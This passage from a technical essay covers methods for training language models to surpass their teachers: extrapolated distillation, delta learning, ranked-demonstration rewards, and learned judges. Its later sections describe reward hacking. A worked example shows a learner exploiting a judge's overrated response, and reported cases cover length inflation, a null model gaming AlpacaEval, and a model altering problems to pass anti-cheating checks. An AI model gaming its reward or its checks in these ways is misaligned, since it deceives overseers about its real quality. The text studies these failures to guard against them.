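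Fang, Zhong and colleagues found that the gap between teacher and learner is a poor guide to what needs improving. On average, it was 3.5 times larger for stylistic words, such as headings and linking phrases, than for mathematical content. Their method therefore bases the size of each update on how far the current learner has moved from its own pretrained version, and applies the update only where the teacher favours the same direction. Their 8-billion-parameter learner scored 76.1%, surpassing its 30-billion-parameter teacher's 73.8%. When they removed the check against the teacher, a smaller learner scored zero on all six tests and gave answers of only 5 to 13 tokens.

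### Extrapolating the learner's own path

Reinforcement learning on correct answers offers another way to check the direction. Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, use it to build a teacher from the learner's own progress. In each round, reinforcement learning moves the learner from an earlier version, the anchor, to a new one. RISE then continues that move with the formula used by ExOPD:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{future}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

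A second version constructs the teacher by extrapolating the weights, as ExPO does. The learner then trains towards this teacher on the answers it has already generated for reinforcement learning. The extrapolation factor starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 by the end of training.

The theory starts from a bound on how far the learner falls short of the best policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and answers have $H$ words,

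$$J(\pi^{\mathrm{best}})-J(\pi) \;\le\; \big[J(\pi^{\mathrm{best}})-J(\mu)\big] + H\sqrt{\bar D/2},$$

where $\mu$ is the teacher and $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per word from learner to teacher, in the situations the learner reaches. The first term is the teacher's own shortfall and the second is the error of an imperfect copy. The proof combines the performance difference lemma with Pinsker's inequality.

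The theorem limits only how far the learner can fall below the best policy. It doesn't prevent the learner from surpassing its teacher, although Li, Yavuz and Joty conclude that a fixed teacher imposes a hard ceiling, and they apply this conclusion to ExOPD too. For ExOPD, the bound should use the extrapolated target instead of the original teacher, and that target may be better than the teacher. The bound is also very loose. For 1,000 words, its second term falls below 0.1 only if the divergence per word is under $2\times10^{-8}$. Li, Yavuz and Joty present the result as a guide to what matters rather than a numerical guarantee.

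A second result gives a safe range for the factor. Suppose training moves along a straight line that leads to the best policy, and the learner has covered a share $s$ of the distance. The extrapolated teacher is closer to the best policy than the learner is exactly when

$$1 < \lambda < \frac{2}{s}-1.$$

Halfway along, any factor below 3 is safe. At 90% of the distance, the limit is about 1.22.

Li, Yavuz and Joty found the same narrowing when they extrapolated the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at several stages of ordinary reinforcement learning and tested the results on the AIME 2024 competition. After 50 steps, a factor of 2 raised accuracy by 7.3 points. After 100 steps, the same factor lowered it by 15 points, and after 200 steps even a factor of 1.5 lowered it by 7.7 points. A single direction accounted for only 68% of the variation in the weights, and three directions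 for about 87%, so the path was not straight.

The main experiments compared RISE with reinforcement learning alone on six mathematics tests.

| Learner | Start | Reinforcement learning alone | RISE, probabilities | RISE, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.2 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| OLMo3-7B | 27.7 | 47.6 | 56.4 | 53.7 |

RISE has no outside teacher to surpass, so these results measure improvement over ordinary training. Extra updates explain only part of the gain. A second pass of reinforcement learning over the same answers brought the two Qwen models to 47.3% and 60.5%. Using the extrapolated weights directly, without distillation, gave 45.6% and 60.3%. Distillation did better, plausibly because it moves the learner only part of the way towards the new target, and the direction is more reliable over that shorter distance.

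The outcome rewards were essential. When Li, Yavuz and Joty removed them and repeatedly extrapolated the changes made by self-distillation, training collapsed within 60 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell to 2.4%, and answers grew to the maximum length.

### A direction from two weaker models

The direction can also come from two models that are both weaker than the learner. This idea underlies Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis. Their learner improved when it was trained to prefer a weak model's answers to an even weaker model's.

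The DPO loss shows the connection with extrapolation. Let $\mu_+$ write every preferred answer and $\mu_-$ every rejected one. By the same steps that gave SPIN's update, the exact solution is

$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\mu_+}{\mu_-}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The learner shifts its own policy in the direction that leads from the weaker model to the better one. In the running example, suppose the better model $\mu_+$ gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the weaker model $\mu_-$ gives them with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Their average scores are 0.40 and 0.25, both below the learner's 0.50, yet with $\beta=0.5$ the learner's win rate against the original teacher rises from 41.1% to 51.1%.

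Geng and colleagues tested extrapolation by counting the sections with bold headings in a model's answers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 such sections on average. After DPO training on pairs in which the preferred answer had three sections and the other had two, it wrote 81.1. Training it instead to copy the three-section answers lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of sections left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

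Here the direction was correct only because they had defined quality as the number of sections. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, which hardly any reader would want. A reader might well prefer three sections to two, but that isn't evidence that the reader would want 81.

In ordinary post-training, Geng and colleagues found that the preferred answers could be worse than the learner's own, as long as they were not much worse. Above that threshold, what mattered most was how much better they were than the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classification method. Even if two weak teachers are each misleading, the difference between their labels can point towards the truth, and learning from it can improve a stronger student with high probability.

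### A reward from ranked demonstrations

Robotics researchers had used the same idea to surpass human and artificial demonstrators. T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) uses ranked demonstrations to train a network that gives each situation a reward, so that better demonstrations receive higher total rewards. The loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to those totals. Reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour with a higher total than the best demonstration.

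*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which produces the ranking automatically. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and ranks the less noisy attempts higher. This requires that the demonstrations be better than random behaviour and that added noise make the clone steadily worse. On simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX could significantly surpass the demonstrator.

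Their theorem gives a condition under which the learner must surpass the demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with absolute weights that add up to at most one, and differs from the true reward by at most $\epsilon_{\max}$ in any situation. Rewards $t$ steps ahead count by a factor $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. Surpassing is certain if

$$J(\pi^{\mathrm{best}}) - J(\mu) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

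where $J(\mu)$ is the average total reward of the demonstrations. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature's expected total between the best policy and the learner.

The right-hand side limits how far the learner can fall below the best policy, so the learner must outperform any demonstrator who falls further below it. A poor demonstrator is easier to surpass, as long as the learner can still infer an accurate reward from the demonstrations. The reward may need to be very accurate: with $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 per situation adds 2 to the right-hand side, so the demonstrations would have to fall short of the best total by more than 2 for the guarantee to hold.

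Rankings help because they rule out many rewards that would fit the demonstrations equally well. Brown and colleagues prove that if each comparison were a random constraint on the weights, about seven comparisons would rule out 99% of the candidate rewards. But $\epsilon_{\max}$ covers every situation, including ones no demonstration reached. The theorem therefore assumes that the learned reward stays accurate outside the demonstrated range, which the demonstrations alone cannot establish.

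### When the direction includes a mistake

All of these methods rely on some form of that premise. In the running example, it fails for c, which is the best response but has a lower implicit reward than b. The premise can also fail in a more damaging way, when the teacher has learned an error along with its skills.

Li, Jiang and colleagues tested this directly. They had models score a list of eight items, and trained the teachers to end the list one item early about 20% of the time. Before distillation, one learner made this mistake in 1.3% of its answers. Plain distillation raised its error rate to about 20%, the teacher's level, and an extrapolation factor of 1.40 raised it to nearly 50%.

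The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ predicts this quite well. With a teacher error rate of 19.4%, an initial learner error rate of 1.3% and a factor of 1.40, the exact target has an error rate of about 43%. The mistake counts as an improvement under the log-ratio because the teacher makes it more often than the reference does.

In another test, the learner at first often continued past the end of the list and never stopped early. It needed to stop sooner, so the teacher's direction was right for correcting that fault. But the learner then stopped early in 9% of answers after plain distillation, and in 95% with an extrapolation factor of 1.40. With a teacher that did not stop early, the same factor produced almost no early stopping.

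Learners that almost never made the mistake at the start mostly did not acquire it within the 42 training steps, even with a factor of 1.40. In this form of distillation, the update to a word is proportional to the probability the learner already assigns it, so rare behaviour changes slowly. This gives some temporary protection against a teacher's errors, but it may also slow the learning of rare good responses. Li, Jiang and colleagues did not test whether it does.

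An outcome reward, as in RISE, can correct the direction when a mistake makes the answer fail, but not when the reward itself is wrong. Li, Yavuz and Joty warn that if a learner finds a way to earn reward without solving the task, extrapolation will amplify that behaviour too.

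## What the judge can certify

A teacher may recognise the best answer even if it seldom writes it. In the running example, the teacher gives c only one time in ten. Suppose it can pick the best of several responses, and a developer draws four of its answers and trains the learner on the one it picks. That answer is c in 34% of cases and b in 65%, and it beats a single answer from the teacher 59.7% of the time. Training on the teacher's choices can therefore make the learner's answers better than the teacher's own. However, the guarantees for preference training all concern the judge's preferences, which may differ from true quality.

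### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the advantage of recognising over writing by filtering a policy's answers. Let the judge $g$ give each response a weight $w_g(y)$, for instance 1 above a pass mark and 0 below it. The filtered policy is $\pi^g \propto \pi\,w_g$, and the generation-verification gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi,g) = J(\pi^g) - J(\pi).$$

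For a single prompt this equals the covariance between weight and quality, divided by the average weight:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi,g) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(w_g(y),\,r(y)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w_g(y)\big]}.$$

The gap is positive only if the judge tends to give more weight to the better answers among those the policy writes. It is zero if those answers are all equally good, or if the judge gives them all the same weight. When $w_g = e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the judge's score, the filtered policy is the exact KL-penalised update, so the gap equals the gain from one exact round of training.

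Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models that had only been pretrained, and had each model grade its own. The results for two Qwen2 models illustrate how much the task matters.

| Task | Model size | Accuracy before filtering | Gain from filtering, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 or less |
| Trivia questions | 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 or less |
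| Small sudoku puzzles | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Small sudoku puzzles | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

They expected no gap on trivia, since a model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for checking it. More surprisingly, the smaller models could not check sudoku solutions, although checking a sudoku is far simpler than solving one. The smallest models also gained nothing on school mathematics under nearly every grading method.

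Song and colleagues also let one model grade another's answers. The gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger writer, whose mistakes are harder to spot. A fixed judge should therefore become less useful as the learner improves. When models trained repeatedly on answers they had graded themselves, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, and many attempts were less likely to include a correct one.

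*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) qualifies the trivia result. It distinguishes factual gaps between verifying and producing an answer from computational ones, as in sudoku, and aesthetic ones, as in recognising good prose. In its experiments, eight open models trained on invented facts learned to verify each fact before they could produce it. With enough training the gap usually closed. It reopened when training moved on to unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to produce the old facts faster than the ability to verify them.

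The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4 on basketball scores from around 2013. The model gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it rejected its own mistakes equally often, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a model's own mistakes look plausible to it. A model can therefore be better at judging facts than at producing them, mainly where the training data mention them often enough for recognition but not for recall. However, Davidson and colleagues found that after a fact had changed, their models produced the new answer but judged both the old and the new one correct.

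### Why a learned judge can help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, fitting a reward model to preference data and then optimising it leads to the same policy as DPO on that data, so the reward model adds nothing. One of these conditions is that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same preferences.

In experiments with Pythia models trained to summarise posts, online DPO clearly beat offline DPO with the same number of updates. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model fitted to the same human preferences chose the best and worst as a training pair. Online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

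Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that the rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, so fewer examples are enough to learn it. Training against the reward model then restricts the search to policies that are optimal under some simple rule. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as reward models of the same size as the policy. They call this the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is fair, because their experiments mostly concern one task.

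### The learner's own likelihood as judge

Self-improvement without any outside judge is possible if a model's most likely answers tend to be its best. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call training towards those answers sharpening. The score of a response is the logarithm of its probability under the starting policy $\pi_0$. With this score, the exact KL-penalised update is

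$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_0^{\,1+1/\beta},$$

which concentrates on the most likely response as $\beta$ shrinks.

This resembles lowering the temperature, but for whole responses instead of single words. Suppose a model begins its response with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. A is followed by one of two equally likely endings, and B always has the same ending. At temperature zero, the model begins with A and gives a response of probability 0.3, even though the most likely response begins with B and has probability 0.4.

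One version of sharpening draws $N$ answers to each prompt and trains on the most likely one. To succeed on all but a share $\epsilon$ of prompts, it needs on the order of $C\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ draws in total, where $C$ is the average over prompts of $1/p$, and $p$ is the probability of the most likely answer. Huang and colleagues prove that no method with a fixed number of draws per prompt can do much better in the worst case. Varying the number of draws from prompt to prompt reduces the factor $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$. In tests with seven models on six tasks, picking the most likely of 50 answers often did better than sampling at temperature zero.

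Sharpening cannot add information that the model lacks, and it fails if the most likely answer is poor. In the running example, sharpening a perfect copy of the teacher helps slightly, just as lowering its temperature does. But sharpening the original learner with $\beta=1$ lowers its win rate against the teacher from 41.1% to 35.3%, because the learner's most likely response is response a. A separate judge could correct this, since its preferences do not depend on which response the learner gives most often.

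### From the judge's error to the true win rate

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the true preference function, meaning what careful people would prefer, and $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ the judge's. Suppose the two differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every pair of responses to every prompt. A win rate is a weighted average of these preferences, with weights that add up to one, so it cannot differ by more than the largest single error:

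$$\big|\hat{\mathcal{P}}(\pi\succ\mu)-\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\mu)\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\Big[\big|\hat{\mathcal{P}}(y\succ y'\mid x)-\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)\big|\Big] \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

A judged win rate above $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ therefore guarantees that the learner has surpassed its teacher. With $\epsilon=0.05$, a judged win rate of 58% means a true win rate of at least 53%. A benchmark adds sampling error, which on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts is about 3.5 points either way at 95% confidence. The learner would need to score about 58.5% for us to be reasonably sure that its true win rate is above half.

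The same bound limits the error from training against the judge. If a policy has the highest possible win rate against the teacher under the judge, its true win rate is within $2\epsilon$ of the best possible, because the judge can overrate that policy by at most $\epsilon$ and underrate the best one by at most $\epsilon$.

Random mistakes do much less harm than this bound suggests. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict with the same probability $\eta$ on every pair. Then

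$$\hat{\mathcal{P}}(\pi\succ\mu)-\tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)\Big(\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\mu)-\tfrac12\Big).$$

If the judge's error rate $\eta$ is below one half, the measured win rate exceeds 50% exactly when the true one does. A judge that is wrong 30% of the time turns a true win rate of 60% into 54%, so the evaluation needs more comparisons but still gives the right result. The result can be wrong, however, if the judge's mistakes favour a particular kind of answer.

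### How training finds the judge's mistakes

Developers usually know a judge's average error on some test set but not its largest error. Even when the average is tiny, training can make the error large. Suppose the running example has a fourth response, d, which is long and confident but no better than a. Its true score is 0, and the judge gives it 4. The learner starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001 for a, b, c and d, and trains with exact iterative DPO at $\beta=1$.

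| Round | Probability of d | Win rate against the teacher, by the judge | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 41.1% | 41.0% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| 2 | 26.6% | 72.9% | 55.5% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 89.6% | 39.0% |
| 4 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 31.5% |

The judge overstates the learner's win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point at the start and by 63 points after four rounds. The learner surpasses its teacher in the first two rounds, then falls below it while the judged win rate continues to rise steadily. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. The bound on $\epsilon$ still holds but isn't useful here, because the judge's largest error, on the comparison of d with c, is 0.76.

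A fixed reference policy limits the damage in this example. With $\beta=1$ the learner would stop at the first row after the start, and with $\beta=0.5$ at the second. But choosing the right penalty requires knowing the true win rates, which the judge does not provide.

Over-optimisation can also arise from chance, even when the judge is right on average. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies offline training on data that mostly cover the best response but contain a single comparison with a poor one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores one point lower still wins 27% of comparisons, so the poor response may win. In the paper's constructed cases with three responses, DPO and several related methods then put too much probability on it. With at least 10% probability, the resulting policy falls more than 0.15 short of the best available, on a scale from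 0 to 1. This holds for any amount of data and, for DPO, any strength of the KL penalty.

Conversely, a good response that rarely appears in the data may lose its few comparisons by chance, and training can then make a good starting policy worse. Rashidinejad and Tian conclude that staying close to the starting policy is not enough protection. Their result matters when a teacher supplies the data, because the teacher's responses may be unlike what the learner already writes.

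### Pessimism and fresh labels

The usual remedy is pessimism, which gives a response a low score when the evidence about it is weak. Let $r^-$ be a cautious estimate that never exceeds the true score $r$, and let $\hat\pi$ maximise its average. For any other policy $\pi^c$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^-] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^c}[r^-] \;=\; J(\pi^c)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^c}[r-r^-].$$

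The only uncertainty that appears in the result is about $\pi^c$'s own responses. If $\pi^c$ is the teacher and the data include many judgements of its answers, the learner's average score is at worst slightly below the teacher's. Without pessimism, errors about every response the learner might move towards also count, so the data must cover all policies rather than one good one.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) derives pessimism from disagreement between policies. The method splits the preference data into parts, trains a cautious form of DPO on each, and gives every response the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies assigns it, up to a correction for each prompt. Suppose one policy gives responses c and d probabilities of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.9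 and 0.1. The lowest values are 0.5 for c and 0.1 for d, which rescale to 0.83 and 0.17, whereas averaging the two policies would give d 0.30. The method improved on DPO for models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, but the guarantee covers only finite tables of prompts and responses. Generating an answer also takes longer on prompts where the policies disagree.

*Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a critic that opposes the learner. In each round, the critic selects a reward that fits the preference data but scores the learner's current answers as low as possible compared with answers from the data. The learner then improves under that reward. It can gain only where the data leave no plausible reward that would score its answers low.

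Both methods guard against uncertainty about the judge's preferences, but not against a judge that is consistently wrong. If the judge overrates long answers, every part of the data will contain that bias, and all the policies will share it.

In iterative training, the judge labels fresh answers in every round, which corrects chance errors but not consistent ones. A response that loses 73% of comparisons can easily win a single one, but it has only about a 1% chance of winning most of 21. As the learner writes it more often, the judge compares it more often and the mistake disappears. The judge repeats a consistent error every time, however, and the example with d already assumes unlimited fresh labels in each round. Ji and colleagues object mainly to the cost of new labels.

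### Inflated claims of surpassing

Length is the best-documented case. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on pairs of answers ranked by a reward model. When they replaced answers from an existing dataset with the model's own, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.4% to 25.2%, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%. Its answers grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 characters. Training in several rounds raised the scores further but made the growth in length worse, even though the reward model ranked new answers in each round.

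Shen and colleagues suspect that the learner's own answers are too similar for the reward model to rank reliably, while the DPO loss still pushes hard to separate them. They adjust the required separation according to how strongly the reference policy already favours the preferred answer. Their hypothesis fits the difficulty that judges have with stronger writers.

Over three rounds of Tsai and colleagues' re-implementation of DNO, the Mistral learner's answers grew from 1,375 characters each to 7,506, and its win rate against GPT-4o more than tripled. Longer answers may contain more useful material, so the growth alone does not prove that the learner exploited its judge. Comparing answers of similar length would help to settle whether it did.

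Judges also tend to favour answers that resemble their own. Tsai and colleagues accepted a narrower margin for pairs in which the learner beat GPT-4o, partly because GPT-4o rates its own answers highly. If the judge is also the opponent, this bias counts against the learner at first, but it can later favour the learner after training on the teacher's answers.

In this second effect, called preference leakage, a judge overrates models trained on data from itself or a related model. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that measured an average leakage score of about 24% when the same model supplied the data and judged the result, and about 3–9% when the two models belonged to the same family. Tsai and colleagues' main runs also used the same model for both. The Llama learner's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-0613 rose from 49.6% to 70.2% with GPT-4o as the training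 judge. It reached 58.9% when a Llama model judged in training and GPT-4o judged only in the evaluation. Leakage could explain part of the difference, but so could better ratings from GPT-4o.

In an extreme case, Zheng and colleagues scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 in 2025 with a null model, which gives the same output to every prompt. Hardly anyone would prefer that output to a real answer, so the judge's error on those comparisons must be close to the largest possible. Ordinary learners don't necessarily find such outputs, but no small $\epsilon$ bounds this judge's error on every pair, so a high win rate alone cannot certify that a learner is better.

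### When the learner is better than its judge

A judge can certify answers better than any it could write, as long as it is right more than half the time and equally often on all pairs. Under these conditions, the formula for random mistakes places no limit on the learner's quality.

Problems arise when the judge can no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones. If it is indifferent between two responses and equally likely to prefer either one to any third, an exact preference update leaves their relative odds unchanged, so the learner stops improving on whatever separates them. If the judge's preferences depend only on superficial differences, such as length or confidence, training rewards those instead. In both cases, the guarantees from earlier sections still hold with $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ in place of $\mathcal{P}$. Each exact round beats the last according to the judge, and the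 judge would not rank a Nash policy below any other, but neither guarantee implies that people would agree.

A judge that was not used in training is a useful check because the learner has not adapted to its particular mistakes, but it helps only if those mistakes differ from the training judge's. In the example with d, a second judge with the true scores would show the fall to 31.5%. One that overrated d by half as much, giving it a score of 2, would still show a win rate of 74% after the fourth round. For their own study, Tsai and colleagues recommend a judge from outside the GPT family, an independent benchmark, and tests for declines in other abilities.

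When a task has checkable answers, training need not rely on the judge's preferences at all, and a few checks can be combined with a judge that takes fewer resources to run. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with this combination. The judge is deliberately biased towards copying a suggested answer, although a policy that always copies is right only 30% of the time. A program can check the final number, but this takes more resources, and the experiment measures how much checking is needed for training to keep favouring correct answers.

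Random checks might have to be frequent. Suppose honest attempts are correct 60% of the time and get an average score of 0.6 from the judge, while copied answers always get 1 from the judge but average 0.3 when checked. If a check replaces the judge's score on a share $q$ of answers, copying scores $1-0.7q$ on average, so honest work scores higher only when $q$ is above 57%. Concentrating the checks on answers with suspiciously high judge scores could reduce the share that needs checking.

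Even a formal check certifies only what it tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports training with about 200,000 calls to Dafny, a system that proves programs correct. The reward on validation tasks rose sharply, to 0.581. But the model could earn part of that reward by writing valid syntax or by altering the problem in ways that passed the anti-cheating checks, so the increase did not establish that it had improved at the original tasks. Subjective work has no such formal check, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies building judges that a stronger writer cannot game as the main open problem.

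Human comparison measures preference most directly. If people prefer the learner's answer in 55% of comparisons, it takes about 400 independent comparisons for a 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split. At 52%, it takes about 2,400. A smaller human sample can also correct an automatic judge. If people label a random selection of the evaluation pairs, developers can estimate the judge's bias from the average difference between the human and automatic verdicts, then subtract it from the full result. But human judges may favour long or confident answers and may miss errors in specialised work. On such tasks, the comparison is most reliable when the judges are experts with enough time to check the answers.
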